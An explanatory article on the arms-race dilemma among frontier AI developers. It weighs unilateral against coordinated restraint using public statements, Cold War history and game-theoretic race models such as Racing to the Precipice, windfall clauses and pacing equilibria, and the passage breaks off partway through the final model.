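# The arms-race dilemma in AI development: can one developer hold back alone, and what must safety research supply?

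## The dilemma and the terms needed to state it

A company or government faces the arms-race dilemma in artificial intelligence (AI) when it fears the technology it is building and would like everyone to build it more slowly, but expects a less careful rival to overtake it if it slows down alone. The dilemma mainly concerns frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) and the states that host them.

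In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement of the problem. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need the option to gain time. But each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask their own employers to stop.

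A race here is a competition in which being first or ahead brings a large advantage and haste raises the risk of disaster. Restraint is any deliberate choice to go slower than one could. It is unilateral if a developer holds back whether or not its rivals do (critics call this unilateral disarmament), and coordinated if each party holds back only if the others do too.

### Four premises

The case against slowing down alone rests on four claims:

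1. Being first, or ahead, is valuable.
2. Safety costs time.
3. A disaster would harm everyone, whoever caused it.
4. Rivals will not wait.

If all four premises hold, a developer that holds back alone gives up its lead and leaves the danger roughly unchanged. Mathematical modellers examine whether that conclusion follows from the premises, and how it changes with the number of rivals or the distance between them. Other kinds of evidence bear on individual premises.

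*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual commercial reasons to be first: the first company can keep its methods secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent. It also concedes that late entrants often do better, because they free-ride on the leader's research and know more about the market. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described a much larger advantage. If AI systems begin to design their own successors, a rival only months behind could fall many technological generations behind, and the leading state might then safely disarm even nuclear-armed opponents. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), doubts that the leading state could safely disarm them, because a defender has decoys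 and alternative delivery systems and an attacker could never test such a strike in the real world. The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability, and measuring it shows how much a developer stands to lose by pausing for a given time.

A developer's safety cost, often called the alignment tax, is the time, money or performance it gives up to make a system safer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Askell and colleagues count testing, careful data selection, research into social effects, and lost revenue from products that a company declines to build. Results from safety research are evidence about the size of this cost, because a technique that made models both safer and more useful would reduce it.

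Another counter-argument is commercial. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, holds that careful practice attracts staff and customers, so competitors copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a race to the top and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, whose success also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company in second place can also prompt others to be more careful, and that a front-runner sets off a race for capability as well as safety.

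Because everyone would share the disaster, haste is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. As Shulman and Armstrong put it, the risk of an accident falls on all of humanity while the benefits of winning go to the winner. Liability law only partly corrects this, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and so may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Surveys can measure how much risk developers, officials and the public believe there is.

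The evidence on the remaining claim, about rivals, is the most varied. It comes from experiments with human players, the history of earlier technologies, and the conduct of developers and governments. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quotes Elon Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor who does so will crush them. Some developers have written this reasoning into their own rules. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework in 2025 saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Research on verification also matters here because it could let developers check whether a rival has slowed down instead of guessing.

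None of the premises has to hold. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why these companies do not cut safety to a minimum. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers penalize companies in an established industry for their failures.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

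| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

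Now suppose the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, because a rushed victory may end in disaster. For example, a 90% chance of the original 4 and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −16 give an average payoff of 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer now does best by matching its rival. If the rival restrains, restraining pays off 3 and racing 2, while if the rival races, racing still pays off 1 and restraining 0. Mutual restraint has become an equilibrium and mutual racing remains one, so the obstacle to restraint is each developer's doubt that the other will restrain. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or an assurance game.

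How much trust does it take? Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will restrain. A should restrain if the expected payoff of doing so is higher than that of racing:

- With a lone racer's payoff of 4, the condition is 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which reduces to 0 > 1. No degree of trust is enough.
- With a payoff of 2, it is 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should restrain once *p* exceeds one half.

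The threshold is two thirds at 2.5 and one third at 1. The more a developer fears the results of rushing, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back.

But both sides have to share the fear. If A puts the lone racer's payoff at 2 and an unworried B still puts it at 4, B will race whatever A does. A, knowing this, will race too, so one sceptic is enough to turn a trust dilemma back into a race. Shulman and Armstrong saw a related problem, which is that the powers most optimistic or most cavalier about the risk are the most likely to take the lead.

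The second table also counts the disaster only against the lone racer, whereas the third premise has it falling on everyone. This simplification matters for a developer thinking of stopping alone. If the payoff from disaster stays at −16 and a single racer brings a 10% chance of it, a developer A that holds back gets −1.6, not 0. If a second racer adds no further risk, joining the race yields −0.7, and A should join. But if two racers hurry each other and raise the chance to 20%, joining yields −2.4, and A does better to hold back even against a rival who never will. With these numbers, holding back becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster with two racers exceeds about 15%. So unilateral restraint can be rational out of self-interest, provided that one more racer adds enough danger. Whether that is so in AI is an empirical question, and people who agree that the technology is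 dangerous can still disagree about it.

The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, A has no reason to hold back even with proof that B will, so the payoffs have to change, through fines, liability, a binding agreement or cheaper safety measures. In the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, the payoffs are already good enough, but the parties lack evidence about each other. Inspection can supply that evidence, and so can a visible first step. If B sees A hold back, B gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by not, so B holds back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would get 4 by not holding back. Askell and colleagues therefore consider the stag hunt the easier problem, since any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

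They add that repeated dealings help because players can build trust and punish betrayal. Very rapid progress would remove that benefit, because nobody can retaliate later if one round of competition settles the outcome.

### Who holds back, and from what

A developer can stop training new models, postpone a training run, withhold a finished model from release, or move staff and computing power from capability to safety. It can also keep a new model away from its own researchers for a time. These choices differ greatly in effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compares two of them using a forecasting model built at his organisation, the AI Futures Project. If a developer waited 14 days before using each new model to help build its successors, and did so throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come a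 median of about two weeks later. Postponing a pretraining run (the long first stage of building a model) by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimates are uncertain, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. But the contrast makes sense where progress comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, because restraint that doesn't slow that work does little to delay progress.

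Pacing is milder than a pause. It means slowing the growth of capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says explicitly that he does not propose to stop training.

Public argument often confuses unilateral restraint with coordinated restraint. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes an enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America must not pause alone. There is also a position that favors unilateral restraint, which Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Mowshowitz quotes him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, this position holds that worried companies and countries must stop, and worried employees must resign, whatever they expect rivals to do. Alexander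 opposes this position but supports a global pause. Mowshowitz thinks people who may be building something lethal need a very good reason not to stop.

Amodei's position shows why the distinction matters. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons for thinking it undesirable. One is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an objection to pausing alone. The other two, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, would count against any pause, including one that everybody joined. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties.

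Calling restraint "unilateral" also requires saying whether the competitors are companies or states. A law that slowed every American developer would be coordinated restraint among the companies but unilateral restraint by the United States. The levels differ because a government can bind all the firms in its territory, while no comparable authority can bind governments. Amodei's three-step plan starts with companies and ends with governments. First, each company admits embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, some of which would need government support to be lawful. The last step is to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that those agreements can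 be verified.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government may attack a rival's AI programme because it believes the rival is close to a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon is possible. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues against caution. She sees a greater danger in a long period of uncertainty about who has what, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage answers that speed itself leads competitors to cut corners.

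### From the Cold War to Asilomar

International-relations scholars of the early Cold War described a security dilemma in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours see a threat and arm in turn, and all end up less safe though none wanted a fight. Writers already disagreed about how to escape it. The 1960 arms-control issue of the journal *Daedalus* carried both Erich Fromm's "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament" and Thomas Schelling's "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization". The reference entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", but allows that one state may take a first step alone in the hope that others will reciprocate.

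People were having the same argument about AI by 2009. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) describes writers who wanted regulation to slow the field, and opponents who replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, just as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. His paper with Armstrong two years later explained how AI differs from nuclear weapons. A bomb is dangerous chiefly when used, whereas advanced AI might cause a catastrophe while it is still being developed. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test could ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations made it extremely improbable, so there is little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global disaster. Verification would also be harder for AI, since the research needs only skilled people and computers, not rare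 materials. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree. They later built a formal model of the race with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Racing to the Precipice*.

By 2017, avoiding a race had become a professional norm, at least on paper. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, include "Race Avoidance", under which teams building AI should cooperate so that none of them skimps on safety. A separate principle opposed an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the computer scientist Dan Weld found it hollow. "It takes two people to race," he told Conn (2017) for *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*; each side would blame the other and keep improving its weapons. His complaint applies equally to "Race Avoidance", which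 calls for cooperation but gives developers no way to know whether others are cooperating.

### What the time would be for

A developer that slowed down, alone or with others, would need a good use for the time. Amodei says he dismissed the calls for a pause in 2023 because nobody had one. In his view, the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He now thinks researchers have plenty to study in current models, and that one or two extra years, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, lists the uses he has in mind: better-run operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei heads one of the leading companies, and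 it would lose no commercial advantage in the slowdown he describes.

Lifland agrees that more time would help but disputes how much is needed. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably unavoidable. If Amodei is right about the one or two years, a front-runner or a single country might conceivably have a long enough lead to take that time, but on Lifland's estimate its lead would be too short.

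In the payoff tables, a warning of catastrophe can lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 if the rival believes it. But the warning doesn't raise the payoff of 0 for a developer who holds back alone, or give either side a way to check what the other is doing. Cheaper safety methods could raise that payoff, and reliable means of inspection could let each side check the other, but both still have to be invented.

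## Models in which rivals choose how much safety to give up

The payoff tables gave each developer only two options, restraint and racing. Real developers choose how much care to take, and some are better at building AI than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both facts in a model simple enough to solve by hand, and many later modellers have built on it.

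### How a lead buys safety

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

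A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The ceiling on ability, μ, determines how much ability matters relative to skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions gains a team ten times as much ground as the largest possible difference in ability if μ is 0.1, but only a tenth as much if μ is 10.

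Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can beat it with a safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives the runner-up a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. So it undercuts the leader when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

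The leader can win again by cutting its own safety slightly, the runner-up can respond in the same way, and both keep cutting until *s* reaches Δ/*e*, where the runner-up gains nothing by cutting further. The winner's safety in equilibrium is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, its safety is 0.2 at *e* = 1 and 0.4 at *e* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 80% at the higher enmity and 60% at the lower.

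The average risk depends on the average lead. The capabilities of *n* teams divide the range from 0 to μ into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1). With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the winner's average safety equals this lead, which is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The risk of disaster is then 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the winner's safety for a given lead, up to full safety at a lead of 0.5. The risk falls to about 0.42 with two teams and 0.67 with five. The paper's general formula gives the same four figures.

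More teams raise the risk because their capabilities sit closer together, which leaves the leader less room to take precautions. More enmity raises it because the runner-up will accept more danger to avoid losing. Lowering enmity never increases the risk in this model, but it doesn't always reduce it. As μ approaches zero, haste alone comes to determine who wins, and teams with any fixed level of enmity above zero take almost no precautions. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for AI, so a figure like 2/3 is not a forecast, but the model is useful for showing the direction of each effect and the reason for it.

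### If the leader refuses to be drawn down

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that keeps full precautions whatever its rivals do, but the outcome can be calculated from their payoffs. If two teams are 0.1 apart, with *e* = 0.5, and both race, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader instead stays at *s* = 1, the runner-up can win with a safety just under 0.9, and the risk falls to about 10%. The leader does better by losing this way than by racing, with a payoff of about 0.45 (half of 0.9) rather than 0.2.

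If there is also a third team, 0.1 behind the runner-up, the result changes. With the leader out of contention, the runner-up has to compete with the third team, and their competition drives safety down to 0.2. The risk returns to 80%, and the former leader gets 0.1, half of what it would have got by racing. Critics of unilateral restraint predict this outcome, and here it occurs because the two remaining teams are so close. With only one serious rival, the leader removes most of the danger by holding back alone.

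The good case depends on two conditions. The runner-up has to believe that the leader won't return to the race, because otherwise the runner-up will cut its precautions further to be sure of winning. The leader also has to gain something from a rival's success. At *e* = 1 it would gain nothing, so it would race, even though its restraint would make a disaster much less likely.

### When knowledge of rivals is dangerous

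The surprising result in the 2013 paper concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, in which all capabilities are public, each team knows only its own, or no team knows even its own. They thought the last case was close to AI research at the time, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

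A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, wins with probability 1/*n*. If it cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds danger in the 1/*n* of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that is above 1, the team chooses full safety. A team that knows only its own capability chooses more safety the more capable it is, with *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

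With μ = 1, these rules and the earlier one produce the following risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Risk is lowest in every column when capabilities are unknown. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on *e* and μ. At *e* = 1, the two are equally dangerous when μ is 1, and public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private as μ grows. With two teams and μ = 2, for instance, the risk is 0.33 if capabilities are private and 0.42 if they are public. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, public knowledge is safer.

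The difference comes from which teams take risks. If capabilities are private, only weak teams do, and because the strongest team always wins, the danger is serious only when all the teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the winner gives up safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, however capable both are. This also explains why the rule that more teams bring more danger can fail. When capabilities are private and ability matters a great deal, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is weak. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. When capabilities are public or nobody knows them, extra teams never make the race safer. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, splitting an industry into more firms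 shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

The information result complicates any plan for rivals to check each other's restraint, because an inspector who confirms that a company has slowed down may also reveal how far it has got. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy, on the other hand, makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. But their information result depends on the assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins.

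Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, remove that assumption. Their two states face nearly the same payoffs, but luck also affects who wins. Its influence shrinks as a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, rises. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the better score is certain to win, as in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are nearly equal and sharply cut their precautions, or that they are far apart and compete less. The second effect is stronger when luck plays a large part. The paper cites Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done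 nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

Decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. In frontier AI, developers who train larger versions of known systems are in a fairly decisive race, while a lab that depends on a new algorithm is not.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. Relaxing the assumption seems to bring the model closer to AI, where companies in second and third place also release powerful models.

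### Races in which careless habits spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to show which strategies take over a population of developers. Its players mostly copy whoever is doing well and occasionally try something else, rather than working out an equilibrium.

In this model, a race takes a set number of rounds, each of which brings in a small income, and the first player to finish wins a large prize. Safe players pay a cost in every round. Unsafe players avoid the cost and move *v* times as fast, so at *v* = 1.5 they finish in two thirds of the time. But a player who is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability *p*, and a player who is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. An inspector may also catch an unsafe player in any round and cancel that round's income. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others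 start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

If the race is short, the prize dwarfs the income from individual rounds and the results follow from a few lines of arithmetic. Payoffs are averages per round, so the same prize is worth more to a player who gets it sooner. Call the prize per round of safe development 1:

- Two safe players share the prize and get 1/2 each.
- Two unsafe players get *v*(1 − *p*)/2 each.
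- An unsafe player who meets a safe one gets *v*(1 − *p*), and the safe player gets nothing.

Everyone is better off with universal safety if 1/2 is more than *v*(1 − *p*)/2, that is, if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*v*. Safe play spreads by imitation only if it earns more than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires *p* to exceed the higher threshold of 1 − 1/(3*v*). Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone, because unsafe play takes over there even though all the players would do better if everyone played safe.

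| Speed gained by unsafe play | Forcing safety lowers average payoffs | Unsafe play spreads, to everyone's loss | Safe play spreads unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | *p* below 9% | *p* from 9% to 70% | *p* above 70% |
| 50% | *p* below 33% | *p* from 33% to 78% | *p* above 78% |
| 100% | *p* below 50% | *p* from 50% to 83% | *p* above 83% |

Even a small gain in speed creates a wide dilemma zone. With more than two players, the zone grows at its upper end and the region where safe play spreads on its own disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain a careless player who will win. Players who copy their opponent's last move don't resolve the dilemma in so short a race.

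The claim that forcing safety does harm when *p* is low needs more caution. In this model a disaster wipes out only a player's winnings. Han and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when the racers share the setback, but a catastrophe could also take what people had before the race. If a disaster also took ten times what each player would earn from a safe race, the threshold below which carelessness benefits everyone would drop from 33% to under 5% at a 50% speed gain. The model is a reasonable guide to regulating ordinary products, where unnecessary delay does real harm and failures are limited, but it can't justify accepting a 30% risk of a global disaster.

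In a long race, income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and the problem can reverse, so that players may take fewer risks than would maximize their average earnings. Han and colleagues use an income of 4 and a safety cost of 1 in their examples. Two safe players share the income, pay the cost and earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each, less the risk of disaster, so with no inspection both do better by being unsafe whenever *p* is below about one half. But players who retaliate do well in long races, so safe behaviour can spread even at risk levels where unsafe behaviour would earn more on average. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in that situation should encourage risk-taking and inspect less. This conclusion has the same weakness as before, because it counts only the players' earnings.

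Regulators seldom know which situation they are in, because the danger of a new technology becomes clear only after people have used it widely. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a follow-up study of the same kind of race, compares punishing unsafe developers with rewarding safe ones, and favours rewards when the level of risk is unknown. In later experiments, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played an idealised AI race.

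### When developers spend safety on speed

In the 2013 model, making safety easier to achieve always lowers the risk. If a given precaution slows a developer less, differences in ability matter more by comparison. This has the same effect as a higher μ, which lowers the risk in every version of the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) describes conditions in which making safety easier to achieve makes a race more dangerous.

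In one model, two states compete for a decisive advantage over many periods. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to deploy the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version it understands better, or nothing. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a shared disaster. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is fully safe, so a state can gain by waiting.

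If researchers reduce the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster, each use of it becomes safer, but states that had been avoiding it may start to use it. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is low and the weaker version carries a 5% risk each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, both states can hold back from using it. If the risk is below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each deployment of the powerful version would be safer. A much larger advance would make the race safer again.

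Stated generally, safety gains backfire when three things are true:

- The rivals are currently refraining from the most dangerous option because of its risk.
- A weaker option is available that is fairly safe and moderately effective.
- The improvement is large enough to end their reluctance but too small to make up for what they do next.

If rivals are already using the most powerful version they have, a safety improvement can't lead them to use a more powerful one, so any improvement reduces the risk. Safety improvements are therefore more reliably useful between bitter enemies, who would have taken the risk anyway.

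Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because the car has become safer. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that it can happen without a rival. A single developer chooses a capability level *C*, given an amount *S* of safety work that others have done. The chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), and survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value the developer places on life without AI, compared with extinction. The developer does best at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at zero if *S* is less than *k*. If *k* is 0, doubling the safety work leads the developer to double the capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. If *k* is 1, the chance of survival falls as safety work increases, from 100% at *S* = 1, where the developer builds nothing risky, to 61% at *S* = 2 and 47% at *S* = 4.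 These figures depend on a survival formula chosen for convenience, and with a different one, the added capability could cancel only part of the safety gain.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model that the group built into an interactive tool with Robert Trager, a co-author of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The group thinks competition can reduce or even cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but that a breakthrough is highly unlikely to increase risk in practice. For risk to increase, the improvement would have to apply at every level of performance, and the contest would have to take a particular mathematical form.

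A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* raises a more basic objection, that AI developers aren't holding back much at present. If they are already going as fast as they can, a safety gain can't lead them to speed up. The essay's author accepts this for current systems but expects it to change once systems could bring enormous benefits if they succeed and enormous harm if they fail. The essay also cites a possible existing case, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. This makes models more reliable and may have made some companies comfortable with releasing more capable ones.

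The objection seems right for a company that would release its next model whatever its tests showed. It is weaker for a company that has promised to withhold a model until it can meet some safety requirement, because a technique that barely meets the requirement also brings the release forward. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a result until it substantially reduces the danger, or might concentrate on making weaker systems safe so that developers use those instead.

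They also qualify the rule that a close race is the most dangerous kind. In their model, a state that is behind may gamble on a technology it barely understands because it has little other chance of winning, and it may grow more careful if it catches up. This happens when enmity is high and the lagging state's technology is good enough to win with. If that state is too weak to win even by neglecting safety, it gives up, and a wide lead is then safer than a tie. A front-runner that slows down may therefore make a desperate rival more careful, but it may also draw a rival that had given up back into the race.

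### Sharing the prize

If enmity between developers makes the race dangerous, they could reduce the danger by agreeing to make losing less bad for the loser. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the 2013 model.

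The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. A second number, *d*, describes how companies feel about those donations. At *d* = 0 a donated dollar is as good to them as one they keep, and at *d* = 1 it is worthless. The winner now values victory at 1 − τ*d*, which is slightly less than before. But the losers also value the donations, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks, and the companies behave as if their enmity were

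*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

In the earlier example, the leader is 0.2 ahead at *e* = 0.5. Without a pledge, it chooses a safety of 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.4. If all the companies pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. The prize is then worth only 0.9 to the leader, but the leader is far more likely to enjoy it, so its expected payoff rises to 0.65. A pledge of about 65% would be enough for full safety and would raise the payoff to 0.87.

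Bova and colleagues find that this holds widely and that the incentive to sign is strongest in the most dangerous races, where a company's expected payoff is so low that it has little to lose. In a typical case with two companies that sign before they know who is ahead, pledging the entire windfall is in a company's interest as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. Companies that learn their positions later rarely want to abandon the clause, although a leader would often like to weaken it.

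A company would still prefer its rivals to sign while it stayed out. Bova and colleagues address this by having the clause take effect only if everyone joins, which makes it a form of coordinated restraint and lets any one company block it. A leader already far enough ahead to choose full safety has nothing to gain from signing, and would refuse once it knew its position. Enforcement is also a problem because, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognised, the winner might be powerful enough to defy the courts. The clause also assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which would be much harder for governments sharing a military advantage than for companies sharing profits.

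In the model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies for the more careful competitor can also fail to improve safety unless that developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals.

### What a single choice leaves out

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once. Repeated undercutting explains how they might reach the equilibrium, but it isn't a sequence of moves in the game. A team can't slow down for three months, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. The model therefore treats restraint as permanent, which exaggerates how much a team would lose by trying it. It also leaves out the possibility that even a short delay could do lasting damage to a team's position, as it might under recursive self-improvement.

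The models also leave out how real developers learn. Developers find out how dangerous their systems are as they build them, and an accident or an alarming test can change several companies' minds at once. In Han and colleagues' model, players react to each other only by copying, and they never learn anything about the risk. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait and learn, but their knowledge grows at a fixed rate however much they spend on research, and neither can sabotage the other's programme. Other modellers let developers choose how fast to build, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) do for two firms that face a common risk of disaster.

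## Models in which rivals can wait, pause or strike first

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed as they watch each other. They ask when firms that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

### Racing and pacing

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Its capability is its accumulated speed, so two months at half speed add as much as one month at full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, and neither firm can affect it.

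The danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) grows with the distance. A firm that pauses above the threshold therefore keeps running a risk until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh count no other harm from it, and note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about society's losses.

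Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns exp(α*A* − β*B*), where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. The pacing profile has different rules for each position:

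- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- The firm in front races to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, and then pauses until the threshold or its rival reaches it. If it is already at the threshold, it moves along with it at speed *g*.
- Firms that are level above the threshold pause until safety catches up, and then both move at speed *g*.

The follower races even in the pacing profile, but its speed adds no danger while it is behind. A slower follower would make the leader wait longer, which would give the leader less reason to wait at all. If safety is very far behind, waiting sacrifices too much growth, and the firms race even under the pacing profile.

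Whether each profile is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing one does. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

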